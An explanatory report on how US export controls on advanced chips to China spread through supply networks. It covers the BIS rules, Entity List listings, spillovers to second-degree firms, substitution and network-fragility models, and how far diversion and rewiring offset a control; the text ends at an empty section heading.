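# How export controls on advanced chips spread through supply networks, and whether rerouted supply undoes them

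## What the controls restrict and how chip firms are connected

Export controls are rules that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2018 it has applied them more and more tightly to China's semiconductor industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated purpose is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to curb the artificial intelligence (AI) and military computing that depend on such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and administers the rules.

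Some controls cover a type of product for the whole of China. Others apply to particular firms, of which the best known is Huawei, a maker of telephones, network equipment and AI chips. Firms in this industry depend on one another. Huawei's suppliers, for example, have other customers and buy from suppliers of their own. A control on one firm can therefore cause losses or gains for firms not named in any rule, and the controlled firm can look for another seller.

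### Who makes an advanced chip

Engineers lay out and test a circuit before it is manufactured, using software sold by the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD use these programs to design the graphics processors (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI computation, but neither owns a factory to make them. Applied Materials in the United States sells many of the machines that chip factories need, and ASML in the Netherlands sells lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Foundries buy these machines and make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is the most advanced foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China.

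An AI processor also needs fast memory beside it. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor quickly enough to avoid delaying it. A packager then mounts the processor and memory on one base. Taiwan's TSMC does this for many of its own customers, and specialists such as ASE, also of Taiwan, compete for the rest. Server makers such as Dell, or Inspur in China, build the finished packages into computers. Data-centre operators such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the computers in bulk and rent out computing time, so a company can use an advanced chip without owning one.

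Buyers have plenty of choice at some of these stages and almost none at others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000 and one with four equal sellers scores 2,500; American competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, where three firms supply essentially everything, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because one firm does nearly 90 percent of the work, and leading-edge lithography, which has one seller, scores 10,000. Akimitsu adds that a higher price for an input at one of these concentrated stages hardly changes the price of the final product, since the input is a small part of its cost, so the danger is losing the input altogether.

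Akimitsu also treats each of these stages as a step with no substitute, which is a little overstated. The Congressional Research Service notes that firms may be able to get around limits on advanced chips by packaging several older ones together. This costs more and works less well, but how closely it can replace an advanced chip matters a great deal for what a control achieves.

### Products, buyers and the reach of American law

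A licence is BIS's permission for a particular sale. BIS announces in advance how it will review applications for each type of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant can expect a refusal, although BIS may still approve the sale. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its merits.

A product control requires a licence for every sale of a given type of item to a given country, whoever the buyer is. BIS defines the item by technical measurements, so sellers can design products that fall just within the limits. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia slowed the link through which the chips exchange data and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800, until BIS tightened the limits a year later. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the terms, moving sales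 to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number the seller ships to American customers, and a check by an independent American laboratory before export.

BIS controls sales to named buyers through the Entity List, its public list of foreign companies, research institutes and individuals that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) describe presumption of denial as the most common licensing policy, but the terms vary by entry. For SMIC, the strict terms cover technology for the most advanced chips but not older generations. Listed firms can still receive exports under licence, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. A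 listing does not automatically cover a firm's separately incorporated subsidiaries.

Neither kind of control would achieve much if it covered only goods made in the United States, since the most advanced chips are made mainly in Asia. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, defines the two rules that extend American jurisdiction abroad.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with particular American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. The version for Huawei covers such goods only if the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into something Huawei makes or orders. For example, this version covers a wafer that TSMC processes in Taiwan on an American machine for Huawei, but not one it processes on the same machine for Apple.

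Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under American jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A foreign machine worth $100 million and bound for China is therefore covered if it contains $30 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $20 million. BIS has set the threshold at zero for some chipmaking tools, so one American chip inside the machine is enough, though it exempts countries with comparable controls of their own.

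If a sale falls within jurisdiction, the seller has to check whether a product control or a listing applies, but the sale does not necessarily need a licence.

### The main steps since 2019

The Congressional Research Service's chronology supplies most of the steps up to September 2025.

- **May 2019.** BIS added Huawei to the Entity List over violations of American sanctions on Iran, as Crosignani, Han and colleagues recount in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024).
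- **2020.** BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei, first in May and then more broadly in August. In December it listed SMIC.
- **October 2022.** BIS restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making advanced chips, to China as a whole.
- **October 2023.** BIS lowered the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800. It also began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries, a requirement that it restated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
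- **December 2024.** BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the country-wide controls, wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and put 140 more entities on the Entity List.
- **January to August 2025.** The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. BIS told design-software firms that sales to China would need a licence, then dropped the demand in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.
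- **September 2025.** BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to firms that listed entities own by half or more; under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) it is on hold until January 10, 2027.
- **December 2025 and January 2026.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records, and BIS changed its review policy the next month.
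- **November 2026.** BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

The effects of Entity List entries are easier to measure than those of the other steps. Each entry has a date and names a firm, so a researcher can identify the firm's suppliers on the day BIS listed it and track them afterwards. A country-wide product control affects many buyers at once and leaves fewer unaffected firms for comparison, which is one reason results from listings may not apply to country-wide rules.

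### Production networks and how to count degrees

A production network is a map of who buys from whom. Each firm is a node, and each trading relationship is a link from seller to buyer. Upstream means towards suppliers, and downstream means towards buyers.

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) mapped the links between chip firms in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*. They used a language model to find every mention of a supplier, customer, partner or owner in 170 million archived pages from chip firms' websites. The resulting network has more than 1,300 firms. Most have only a few links, while a small number of hubs have many. A firm two links away from a target may therefore have nothing in common with it except that both deal with the same hub.

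The maps are also incomplete. Köse and colleagues compared theirs with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database that researchers often use. Among the firms in both, the commercial database had 3,031 supply links and the new map had 1,692, but they shared only 380. A researcher who relies on one source will miss some real connections and so treat some exposed firms as unaffected. If those firms are in the comparison group, the measured effect of a control will probably be too small.

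Distance in a network is the number of links between two firms, counted here from the named firm. The named firm's direct suppliers and customers are its first-degree partners. Firms two links away, such as a supplier's supplier or a supplier's other customer, are its second-degree partners.

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese server maker buys processors from an American chip supplier and circuit boards from a Chinese parts supplier. The parts supplier buys copper foil from a fourth firm. The chip supplier also sells to a Chinese maker of medical scanners that is not on any list. BIS then adds the server maker to the Entity List, and the chip supplier stops selling to it.

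The chip supplier loses a customer. The server maker, short of processors, builds fewer servers and orders fewer boards, so the parts supplier loses sales and buys less foil, even though its boards are not restricted. The effect on the scanner maker is harder to predict. The chip supplier may offer it the unsold processors at a discount, or may stop selling to it too, for fear that it will pass processors on to the server maker.

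Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers of newly listed Chinese firms also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. In *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, they suggest that suppliers may have feared illegal re-export and may also have taken the listings as a "wake-up call" about the possibility of further controls.

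Some studies count links from the forbidden sale instead of from the named firm. They treat both the buyer and the seller as the starting point of the shock, so every firm on the seller's side counts as one link closer to it.

| Firm in the example | Links from the named firm | Links from the forbidden sale |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker (the target) | 0 | 0 |
| Chip supplier | 1 | 0 |
| Parts supplier | 1 | 1 |
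| Copper-foil maker | 2 | 2 |
| Scanner maker | 2 | 1 |

The scanner maker is a second-degree partner under one way of counting and a first-degree partner under the other, so two papers can report different "second-degree" effects and both be right.

### What a leak can mean

Writers on export controls often say that a control leaks, sometimes meaning harm to non-targeted firms, such as the parts supplier's lost orders, and sometimes meaning gains to non-targeted firms. Together, these harms and gains are the control's spillover. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese firms earned more revenue after the listings. Their example is ASML. While American controls restricted the flow of US-made chip technology to China, the targets bought more of ASML's lithography machines, and the Dutch government restricted the company's exports only several years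 later.

Diversion occurs when controlled goods or computing power reach the restricted user by another route, such as through a front company, a smuggler or a data centre abroad. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used chip-design firms as go-betweens to have TSMC make its Ascend AI chips. It also reports that some of the Chinese firms BIS listed in September 2025 were accused of supplying restricted chipmaking equipment to SMIC.

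ASML's extra sales were a spillover that replaced some of what the targets had lost, but they were not diversion, because the rules then in force did not forbid them. Other cases are less clear. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list the new company, which resumed buying from American suppliers. Formally, the suppliers were making ordinary sales to an unlisted firm. But Huawei reportedly transferred research teams and technology with the business, so someone who sees Honor as Huawei under another name would call those sales diversion.

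Rewiring means a lasting change in who buys from whom after a control, as when a listed firm finds a Chinese supplier and stays with it. A firm that has rewired has less to lose from the next control than one that relies on diversion, because a firm that smuggles American chips still depends on them and better enforcement can cut it off again.

The first question is how far spillovers travel from the named firm, meaning how large the losses and gains are at first-degree partners and how much second-degree partners add to the total. The second is how much of the intended restriction remains once diversion and rewiring have had time to work. A convenient measure is the offset share, the part of the lost supply that the target replaces from all other sources, adjusted for quality. Suppose a control takes away 100 advanced chips, and the target then gets 30 of the same chips through smugglers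 and buys 40 Chinese chips that each do half the work. The replacements are worth 30 plus 20 of the original chips, so the offset share is 50 percent and half of the restriction remains.

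## Theory of how a shock to one firm reaches firms two links away

When an export control blocks a sale, the seller loses an order and the buyer loses an input. The seller then buys less from its own suppliers, which passes the loss upstream, and the buyer has less to sell, which passes the loss downstream. The loss from lower orders usually shrinks at every link, but a missing input can cause a larger loss at the second link than at the first.

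### Lost orders shrink as they move upstream

Economists trace lost orders with an input-output table, a grid of spending shares called A. Each column is a buyer, each row is a supplier, and each entry is the amount the buyer spends on that supplier per dollar of the buyer's own sales. If the server maker in the earlier example spends 30 cents of every sales dollar on the parts supplier's circuit boards, the entry in the server maker's column and the parts supplier's row is 0.30.

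Let d stand for the sales that the named firm loses. Multiplying d by A gives Ad, the orders that the named firm no longer places with its first-degree suppliers. Those suppliers then cut their own orders, and multiplying by A again gives A²d, the loss at second-degree suppliers. Carrying on gives

total lost sales = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …

The terms shrink because part of every firm's revenue goes to wages, taxes and profits instead of inputs. The sum is therefore finite and equals (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis.

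Suppose every firm spends half its revenue on inputs and the named firm loses sales of 100. The first column of figures below shows how the loss spreads when each firm cuts its orders in proportion to its lost sales. In the second, each firm cuts its orders by only half as much, perhaps because it expects sales to recover.

| | Loss passed on in full | Half as much passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Named firm | 100 | 100 |
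| First-degree suppliers | 50 | 25 |
| Second-degree suppliers | 25 | 6.25 |
| All further suppliers | 25 | 2.1 |
| Second degree as share of spillover | 25% | 19% |
| Second degree as share of total | 12.5% | 5% |

More generally, if each firm passes on a fraction a of its lost sales, first-degree suppliers lose a times the original loss and second-degree suppliers lose a² times. The spillover across all degrees is a/(1 − a) times the original loss. The second degree's share of that spillover is a(1 − a), which is at most one quarter, when a is one half. Its share of the total loss, including the original, is a²(1 − a). If a is below one half, most of the loss stops before the second link, and if a is higher, more of it reaches the third and fourth. A study that finds second-degree firms bearing most of the spillover is therefore probably measuring something other than lost orders.

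One half is a realistic value for a firm that passes on its losses in full. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) found that American industries spent an average of 55 cents per dollar of output on intermediate inputs between 1972 and 2002.

Adding up lost sales counts some money more than once, because a server's price includes the price of its boards, and a board's price includes the price of its foil. Value added, meaning sales minus purchased inputs, avoids this. In the full pass-on case, each firm's value added is half its sales, so the economy loses 200 in sales but 100 in value added. The second-degree shares are the same under both measures.

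The forbidden sale also starts its own series of losses. If the chip supplier loses a $20 million order from the server maker, it loses the full $20 million no matter how many servers the server maker still sells. If the chip supplier also spends half its revenue on inputs, its foundry and memory maker, which are two links from the named firm, then lose $10 million between them. A calculation that includes both series has to leave chips out of the server maker's column, or it will count the $20 million order twice.

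In real networks, a shock can reach the same firm by several routes. Suppose the server maker loses $100 million in sales and spends 30 cents of each dollar on boards and 20 cents on power supplies. The board maker and the power-supply maker buy copper foil from the same company, spending 20 percent and 10 percent of their revenue on it. The foil company loses $6 million through the board maker and $2 million through the power-supply maker, and the A²d term adds the two. If the server maker also spent 5 cents of each dollar on foil from that company, the foil company would be a first-degree supplier that loses $13 million, $8 million of it through second-degree routes. A researcher who sorts firms by their shortest distance from the target would attribute all $13 million to first-degree effects.

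### Missing inputs can cost more further downstream

The damage from a missing input depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a buyer can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Many economic models set it to 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which output is the product of all inputs, each raised to the power of its share in costs. At an elasticity of zero, the firm must use its inputs in fixed proportions and cannot produce without the missing one.

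Take an input worth 5 percent of a firm's output, and cut its supply by a fifth while every other input stays the same. Under Cobb-Douglas, output falls to 0.8 to the power 0.05, or 0.989 of its old level, a loss of 1.1 percent. If the input is essential, the firm loses 20 percent. For an elasticity σ between these cases, output as a fraction of its old level is

[0.05 · x^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.95]^(σ/(σ − 1))

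where x is the fraction of the input that remains.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when a fifth of the input goes | Output lost when four-fifths go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 72% |
| 0 (essential) | 20% | 80% |

At an elasticity of 0.1, the firm copes fairly well with losing a fifth of an input but nearly stops producing when it loses four-fifths. An input can therefore seem replaceable in ordinary shortages but be close to essential when a control removes most of it.

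Suppose a server maker buys $1 million of chips a year and sells $20 million of servers to a data-centre operator. The operator sells $80 million of computing time to a software company with sales of $160 million. Each firm has only one supplier of the chips, servers or computing time it buys. An export control then cuts off a fifth of the server maker's chips, worth $200,000.

| Firm | Loss under Cobb-Douglas | Loss if every input is essential |
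|---|---|---|
| Server maker (named firm) | $0.22 million | $4 million |
| Data-centre operator (first-degree customer) | $0.22 million | $16 million |
| Software company (second-degree customer) | $0.22 million | $32 million |

Under Cobb-Douglas production, the dollar loss stays about the same at each link, because firms buy an input until another dollar spent on it adds about a dollar of output. With essential inputs, the percentage loss stays the same, so the dollar loss grows with the size of the business that depends on the chips. The one-quarter ceiling on the second-degree share does not apply in this case.

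Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, work out the essential-input case for a whole economy. In their short run, suppliers, prices, the allocation of labour and production methods are all fixed. When a producer's output falls, its deliveries to each customer fall by the same percentage. Each customer's output then falls to the level that its scarcest input allows, its own deliveries shrink to match, and the process repeats until nothing changes. For a 5 percent shortage of integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion, they estimate a short-run loss of $250 billion, because the final goods that contain the circuits are worth about $5 trillion. In the long run, when the economy can put more resources into making circuits, the cost is about $25 billion.

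The short-run loss is at most the percentage cut multiplied by the value of all final goods that use the input directly or indirectly. It reaches this limit if the disruption hits every producer of the input and all makers of the same good use the same inputs. This helps explain why the foreign direct product rule matters, since it can also block Taiwanese and Korean sellers and so bring the target much closer to an industry-wide shortage.

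Effects that reach a firm by different routes combine differently downstream than upstream. A server maker that loses 20 percent of its chips and 5 percent of its memory loses 20 percent of its output, because the chip shortage already limits how many servers it can build. Adding the effects of the two shortages, as A²d does with lost orders, would overstate the harm.

When a buyer is short of one input, it also orders less from its other suppliers. In the earlier example, if the server maker normally buys $2 million of boards and builds a fifth fewer servers, its board supplier loses $400,000 in sales, twice what the chip supplier loses.

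Cobb-Douglas models leave out the upstream effect of a supply shock. *Networks and the Macroeconomy* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2015) shows that in these models demand shocks move upstream and supply shocks move downstream. In the example from VoxEU's *Networks and macroeconomic shocks*, better productivity in tyre making affects carmakers, while government spending on cars affects tyre makers. A supply shock does not also move upstream because a firm that produces less can charge more, and under Cobb-Douglas the two changes cancel, so its spending on inputs stays the same. The changes are unlikely to cancel for a listed server maker. Its unlisted rivals still have chips, so it cannot raise its prices much, and it has no use for boards without processors.

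### Why a chip can act as an essential input

Some of the chips whose shortage held up production during the pandemic were very cheap. Elliott and Jackson cite a power-supply chip that costs about six cents when bought by the thousand. A carmaker would pay a hundred times as much to avoid stopping a production line, and in a smoothly working market it would outbid buyers who need the chip less. In practice, contracts fix prices and suppliers share out what they have. New capacity can take months or years to build, and a manufacturer that has designed its product around one chip cannot quickly switch to another.

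The concentration of chip production makes the problem worse. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the processors built for AI work, according to Akimitsu. A buyer cut off from that firm may find no other maker of an equivalent product.

The case for treating AI chips as essential is weaker when the buyer wants computing power in bulk. A data centre can partly make up for slower chips by installing more of them, at a higher cost in electricity, space and networking, whereas a phone maker cannot replace one new processor with four old ones. The elasticity of substitution for the same generation of chips may therefore be moderate for one listed firm and close to zero for another.

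Firms also find it easier to replace a lost input over time. Elliott and Jackson note that studies of natural disasters suggest firms can hardly do so within a quarter but have some success within a year. Elliott and Jackson's short-run figures therefore probably describe the first months after a listing better than its lasting effect. Adjustment is likely to be slower for chips than for most goods, because the United States also restricts the machines that a Chinese factory would need to make a replacement.

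### Firms that share a supplier

The arithmetic so far follows one shock along a chain, but it doesn't show whether shocks to individual firms or industries affect the whole economy. The traditional view was that they have little effect because good luck in one place cancels bad luck in another. If an economy consists of n equally important industries with independent shocks, its overall volatility is proportional to 1/√n, which is small when n is large.

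Acemoglu and colleagues proved in their 2012 paper that shocks to individual industries may not average out across the economy when industries buy from one another. They define an industry's degree as the sum of its shares in the input purchases of all other industries, so a supplier of widely used inputs has a high degree. An industry's second-order degree is the sum of its customers' degrees, each weighted by how much that customer relies on the industry. A small producer of a chemical that every chip factory needs might have a low degree and a high second-order degree.

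One of their examples compares two economies with the same list of degrees, so they can't be distinguished by their direct links alone. Each has one large supplier, a group of medium-sized suppliers and many industries that supply nobody. In the first economy, the medium-sized suppliers all buy from the large one. Volatility there never fades, however finely the economy is divided into industries, because a shock to the large supplier reaches everybody through the medium-sized ones. In the second, the medium-sized suppliers have no supplier in common, and volatility does fade, though it can do so more slowly than 1/√n.

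The general theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues sets a minimum for the volatility of total output, with three parts. The first is the traditional 1/√n, where n is the number of industries. The second grows with the inequality of degrees, and the third grows with a "second-order interconnectivity coefficient", which is high when important suppliers depend on the same suppliers. In American data from 1972 to 2002, first- and second-order degrees were both very unequal, second-order degrees more so. Acemoglu and colleagues make a rough extrapolation to 2,295 industries, each with a volatility of 5.8 percent. The traditional argument implies a volatility of total output of 0.1 percent. Including direct links raises this to about 0.7 percent, and including second-order links raises it to about 1.8 percent, close to the 2 percent observed for American GDP. Second-order links therefore account for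 much of the difference from the traditional estimate.

The theorem applies to export controls only indirectly, because it concerns many random productivity shocks, assumes Cobb-Douglas production, and has shocks move downstream from suppliers. It still shows that a control on a supplier with few direct customers may spread far through the network, so the number of direct customers is a poor guide to the control's reach.

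The paper opens with Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asking the US Senate in November 2008 to support his rivals General Motors and Chrysler. He argued that the three companies shared suppliers, so the collapse of either rival could disrupt Ford's production within days or even hours. Ford was a second-degree partner of General Motors, as the scanner maker is of the listed server maker.

In the model, lost demand at General Motors cannot hurt Ford through a shared supplier, because the model assumes constant returns to scale, so a supplier that loses one customer can serve the others at the same cost as before. Mulally's argument depends on fixed costs, which a supplier has to pay however little it sells. A parts maker that can no longer cover them may close, and Ford then loses its parts. Chip design and chip factories have very large fixed costs, so a chip supplier that loses a big Chinese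 customer may eventually charge its remaining customers more or develop fewer new products for them.

### Large cuts do more than proportional harm

For small shocks, the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the percentage loss to the economy equals the percentage fall in a producer's productivity multiplied by that producer's sales as a share of GDP. This holds regardless of the network's shape or how easily buyers can switch inputs.

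Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that Hulten's rule is only a first approximation. Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales of about 4 percent of GDP, so by this rule losing a large part of either would do equal harm. Their correction adds a term for how the producer's share of spending changes as the shock grows. When users cannot do without a product, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so its share of spending goes up and each further cut does more harm than the last. They call this effect "second-order" because it grows with the square of the shock. The name does not refer to second-degree partners or to the second-order links in the 2012 paper.

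Their example is the oil crisis of the 1970s. They estimate that oil production fell 13 percent below its trend. Oil made up 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.23 percent. By 1979 oil's share had risen to 7.6 percent, and using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, raises the estimated loss to 0.61 percent. The same method could work for a listed firm. If its spending on a restricted type of chip rises sharply as a share of its costs, the chip is hard to replace, and an estimate that uses only the share before the listing will be too low.

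A shortage does the most harm when the economy cannot shift workers and other resources into making the scarce good. In the simplest version of Baqaee and Farhi's model, the correction is 1/σ times as large when labour cannot move between industries as when it can move freely, so it is ten times as large when the elasticity σ is 0.1. Their model of the American economy reproduces the observed swings in industries' shares of sales much better when labour cannot move, which suggests that resources move slowly in practice. Combining chip controls with controls on chipmaking equipment is an attempt to stop the target from either buying the chip or putting its own resources into making it.

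Baqaee and Farhi point out that the elasticity of substitution tends to be low between industries but is usually high between firms in the same industry. A data centre needs servers, for example, but can buy them from another company. A control on one server maker among many therefore does less harm downstream than it would if that firm's servers were irreplaceable, and some of its lost sales go to rivals. A control on a country's whole supply of advanced chips leaves buyers there with fewer alternatives. Where one firm is effectively the whole industry, as ASML is in leading-edge lithography, its product is as hard to replace as the industry's.

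The effect of a shortage also depends on how many products need the input. In one of their examples, only some goods require energy, so consumers can soften a shortage by buying more of the others. They can't do this if every good requires energy. Ordinary chips are close to being a universal input in manufacturing, but AI accelerators are not, since many businesses don't use them.

### Stocks, spare capacity and firms that gain

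Inventories delay the effect of losing an input. A buyer with three months' supply can withstand a complete cut-off for three months, or a 20 percent shortfall for fifteen months. Firms that expect a control can also stock up, which raises their suppliers' sales before the listing and makes the later fall look steeper.

Inventories can temporarily enlarge the loss for upstream suppliers. A server maker that expects to sell a fifth fewer servers also needs fewer boards in stock, so it cuts its orders by more than a fifth until its stock falls to the new level. The board maker may do the same with foil. During these months, the fraction a can exceed the share of revenue that firms normally spend on inputs, and second-degree suppliers may lose more than the first table implies.

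How far the shock spreads in either direction depends on unmet demand and spare capacity. If the American chip supplier has other buyers waiting, it can sell them the chips meant for the target, so it has almost no loss to pass upstream. If a foreign rival has idle machines, it can supply the target without taking chips from its existing customers. If its factory is full, each chip it sells to the target is one fewer for those customers. They are two links from the target, and the control can harm them even if they have never dealt with an American supplier.

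*How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) models such redirected sales. In the model, a country that stops selling to a target produces as much as before and divides the unsold goods among its other buyers in proportion to their previous purchases. If a supplier sold a quarter of its output to the target, its other buyers each receive a third more. Their customers may then gain too. The target can also benefit indirectly. A ban on coal sales to the target could give a steelmaker elsewhere more coal, and that steelmaker might sell the target more steel. The equivalent for chips is a foreign data centre that buys processors a listed firm cannot buy and rents computing time to that firm.

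When Veetil applies the model to some 3,500 country-industry pairs, the suppliers whose loss would hurt India most are nearly all in fossil fuels, mining and related industries. This is partly because the model assumes Cobb-Douglas production, in which an input matters in proportion to its value, so losing a cheap but indispensable chip has little effect. The model also assumes that unsold goods are divided evenly. In practice, a supplier chooses which customers to favour and the target chooses whom to approach next, so working out who gains requires a model in which the links can change.

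## Models of rewiring and simulations of chip decoupling

Economists study changes in the links between firms either by modeling how firms choose their suppliers or by simulating a break in a real market under a fixed rule for who replaces whom. With both methods, the result depends on how well a buyer can replace what it has lost, which the offset share measures.

### Working out the offset share

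Suppose a Chinese firm used to buy 100 advanced chips a year from American sellers, and an export control cuts this to 10, sold under licence. The firm replaces some of the 90 lost chips from three other sources.

| New source | Chips bought | Quality relative to the American chip | Worth in American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers in third countries | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Chinese makers | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
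| Diversion of American chips | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | | 37 |

The offset share is the total in the last column divided by the number of chips lost, which is 37/90, or 41 percent. The 10 licensed chips do not count because the control did not block them. Ignoring quality would give 50/90, or 56 percent, and counting only Chinese chips would give 13 percent. Writers who disagree about whether a control has failed are sometimes using different versions of this fraction.

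The fraction also depends on what the target would have bought without the control. If its demand would have grown to 150 chips, it has lost 140, and the same 37 replacements make up 26 percent of that loss. In a market that grows as fast as AI computing, the assumed demand can matter more than the quality estimates.

The judgement should also account for cost and time. If third-country chips cost 1.2 times the American price, Chinese chips 1.5 times and smuggled chips twice, the target spends what 70 chips cost at the old price and gets the performance of 37, so it pays nearly 90 percent more per unit of performance. A target that recovers nothing in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 41 percent in the third has made up about a fifth of its losses over the period. The best American chips also improve in the meantime. If they double in performance while Chinese chips stay the same,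 the Chinese quality factor drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and the offset share falls to 34 percent even though the target buys the same chips as before.

Rerouted supply therefore undoes a control only if the target gets roughly the quantity and quality of chips it would otherwise have had, at a similar cost, and soon enough that the delay doesn't matter. Targets often meet one of these conditions, but a target that has replaced the full number of chips it lost may still be far behind on quality, cost and timing.

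### Firms that pay more for a safer supplier

Some rewiring happens before any control takes effect. In *Endogenous Production Networks under Supply Chain Uncertainty*, Kopytov, Mishra and colleagues (2024) model firms that choose suppliers while unsure how reliable each will be. They find that when uncertainty rises, firms move towards more stable suppliers, even if those suppliers charge more, which makes the economy less volatile but also reduces output.

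In a hypothetical case, a Chinese buyer can choose between an American chip for $100 and a Chinese chip that does the same job for $110. Each year there is a one-in-five chance that a listing cuts the buyer off from the American chip and costs it $60 per chip in lost sales. This raises the expected cost of the American chip to $112, so the Chinese chip, which carries no such risk, is the better purchase even though BIS has not restricted anything. If the chance were one in ten, the expected cost would be $106 and the buyer would still buy the American chip.

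Early switching makes it harder to measure what a control achieves. A buyer that switched before the listing loses little on the day it is listed, so a comparison of its sales before and after will show a small effect. But the buyer was already paying more for chips, and the American seller had already lost the customer. Kopytov and colleagues calibrate their model to the American economy and to supply disturbances in general, so it supports the direction of the effect for chip controls but does not estimate its size.

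### Networks that fail abruptly

Firms can also protect themselves by keeping several suppliers for each input. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, ask how well this works when every supplier has suppliers of its own. In their model, a firm needs several customised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Each relationship works with probability x, which they call its strength. A strike, a late delivery or a misunderstood specification can make a relationship fail.

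Let r be the probability that a supplier is itself able to produce. Then xr is the probability that a given supplier delivers. If the firm has n possible suppliers for an input, the probability that none delivers is (1 − xr)ⁿ, and the firm gets the input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ. It needs all m of its inputs, so the probability that it can produce, as Elliott and colleagues write it, is

[1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ]ᵐ

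The result for one layer of firms becomes r for the layer that buys from it, and so on down the chain. With two inputs and two suppliers per input, the formula gives these shares of firms able to produce.

| Strength of each relationship | After 4 layers | After 10 layers | After very many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 78% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 0% | 0% |

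In a very long chain, 79 percent of firms can produce when strength is just above a threshold of about 0.84, and almost none can when it is just below. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. In a chain of four layers, the share of firms that can produce follows a steepening slope with no sudden drop, so the result matters most for products with many specialised stages, such as advanced chips.

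Elliott and colleagues show that firms often invest too little in their supply relationships to protect the network from small disruptions. A firm that makes its supply more dependable also helps its customers and their customers, but it earns only its own profit. When production is very profitable relative to the cost of maintaining relationships, firms invest enough to be safe. When it is barely profitable, the network cannot operate. In a range of cases in between, firms' own choices leave the network at a point where a small disruption can make output collapse, which a planner who cared about total output would never do. One fragile product also makes every product that depends on it fragile.

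The same formula shows how much more damage a broad control does than a narrow one. In a long chain with a strength of 0.90, a control that removes one of the target's two suppliers for one input, and affects no other firm, lowers the target's chance of being able to produce from 97 to 85 percent. A control that removes one of two suppliers for every input at every firm in a four-layer chain lowers it to 4 percent. Suppliers' caution can have a similar effect to a broad rule. Crosignani and colleagues found that American firms dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. This weakens many relationships a little at once, which is the most damaging kind of shock in the model.

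The model fits the chip industry imperfectly. It assumes that all firms are small, so no single failure matters, whereas an interruption at TSMC would affect most designers of advanced chips. It also treats a firm as either able or unable to produce, so it leaves out targets that keep producing with inferior parts. The model implies that inputs must be considered together when estimating the offset share, because a target that has replaced 41 percent of its processors cannot build servers with them if it has no source of fast memory.

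### What a target can adjust, and when

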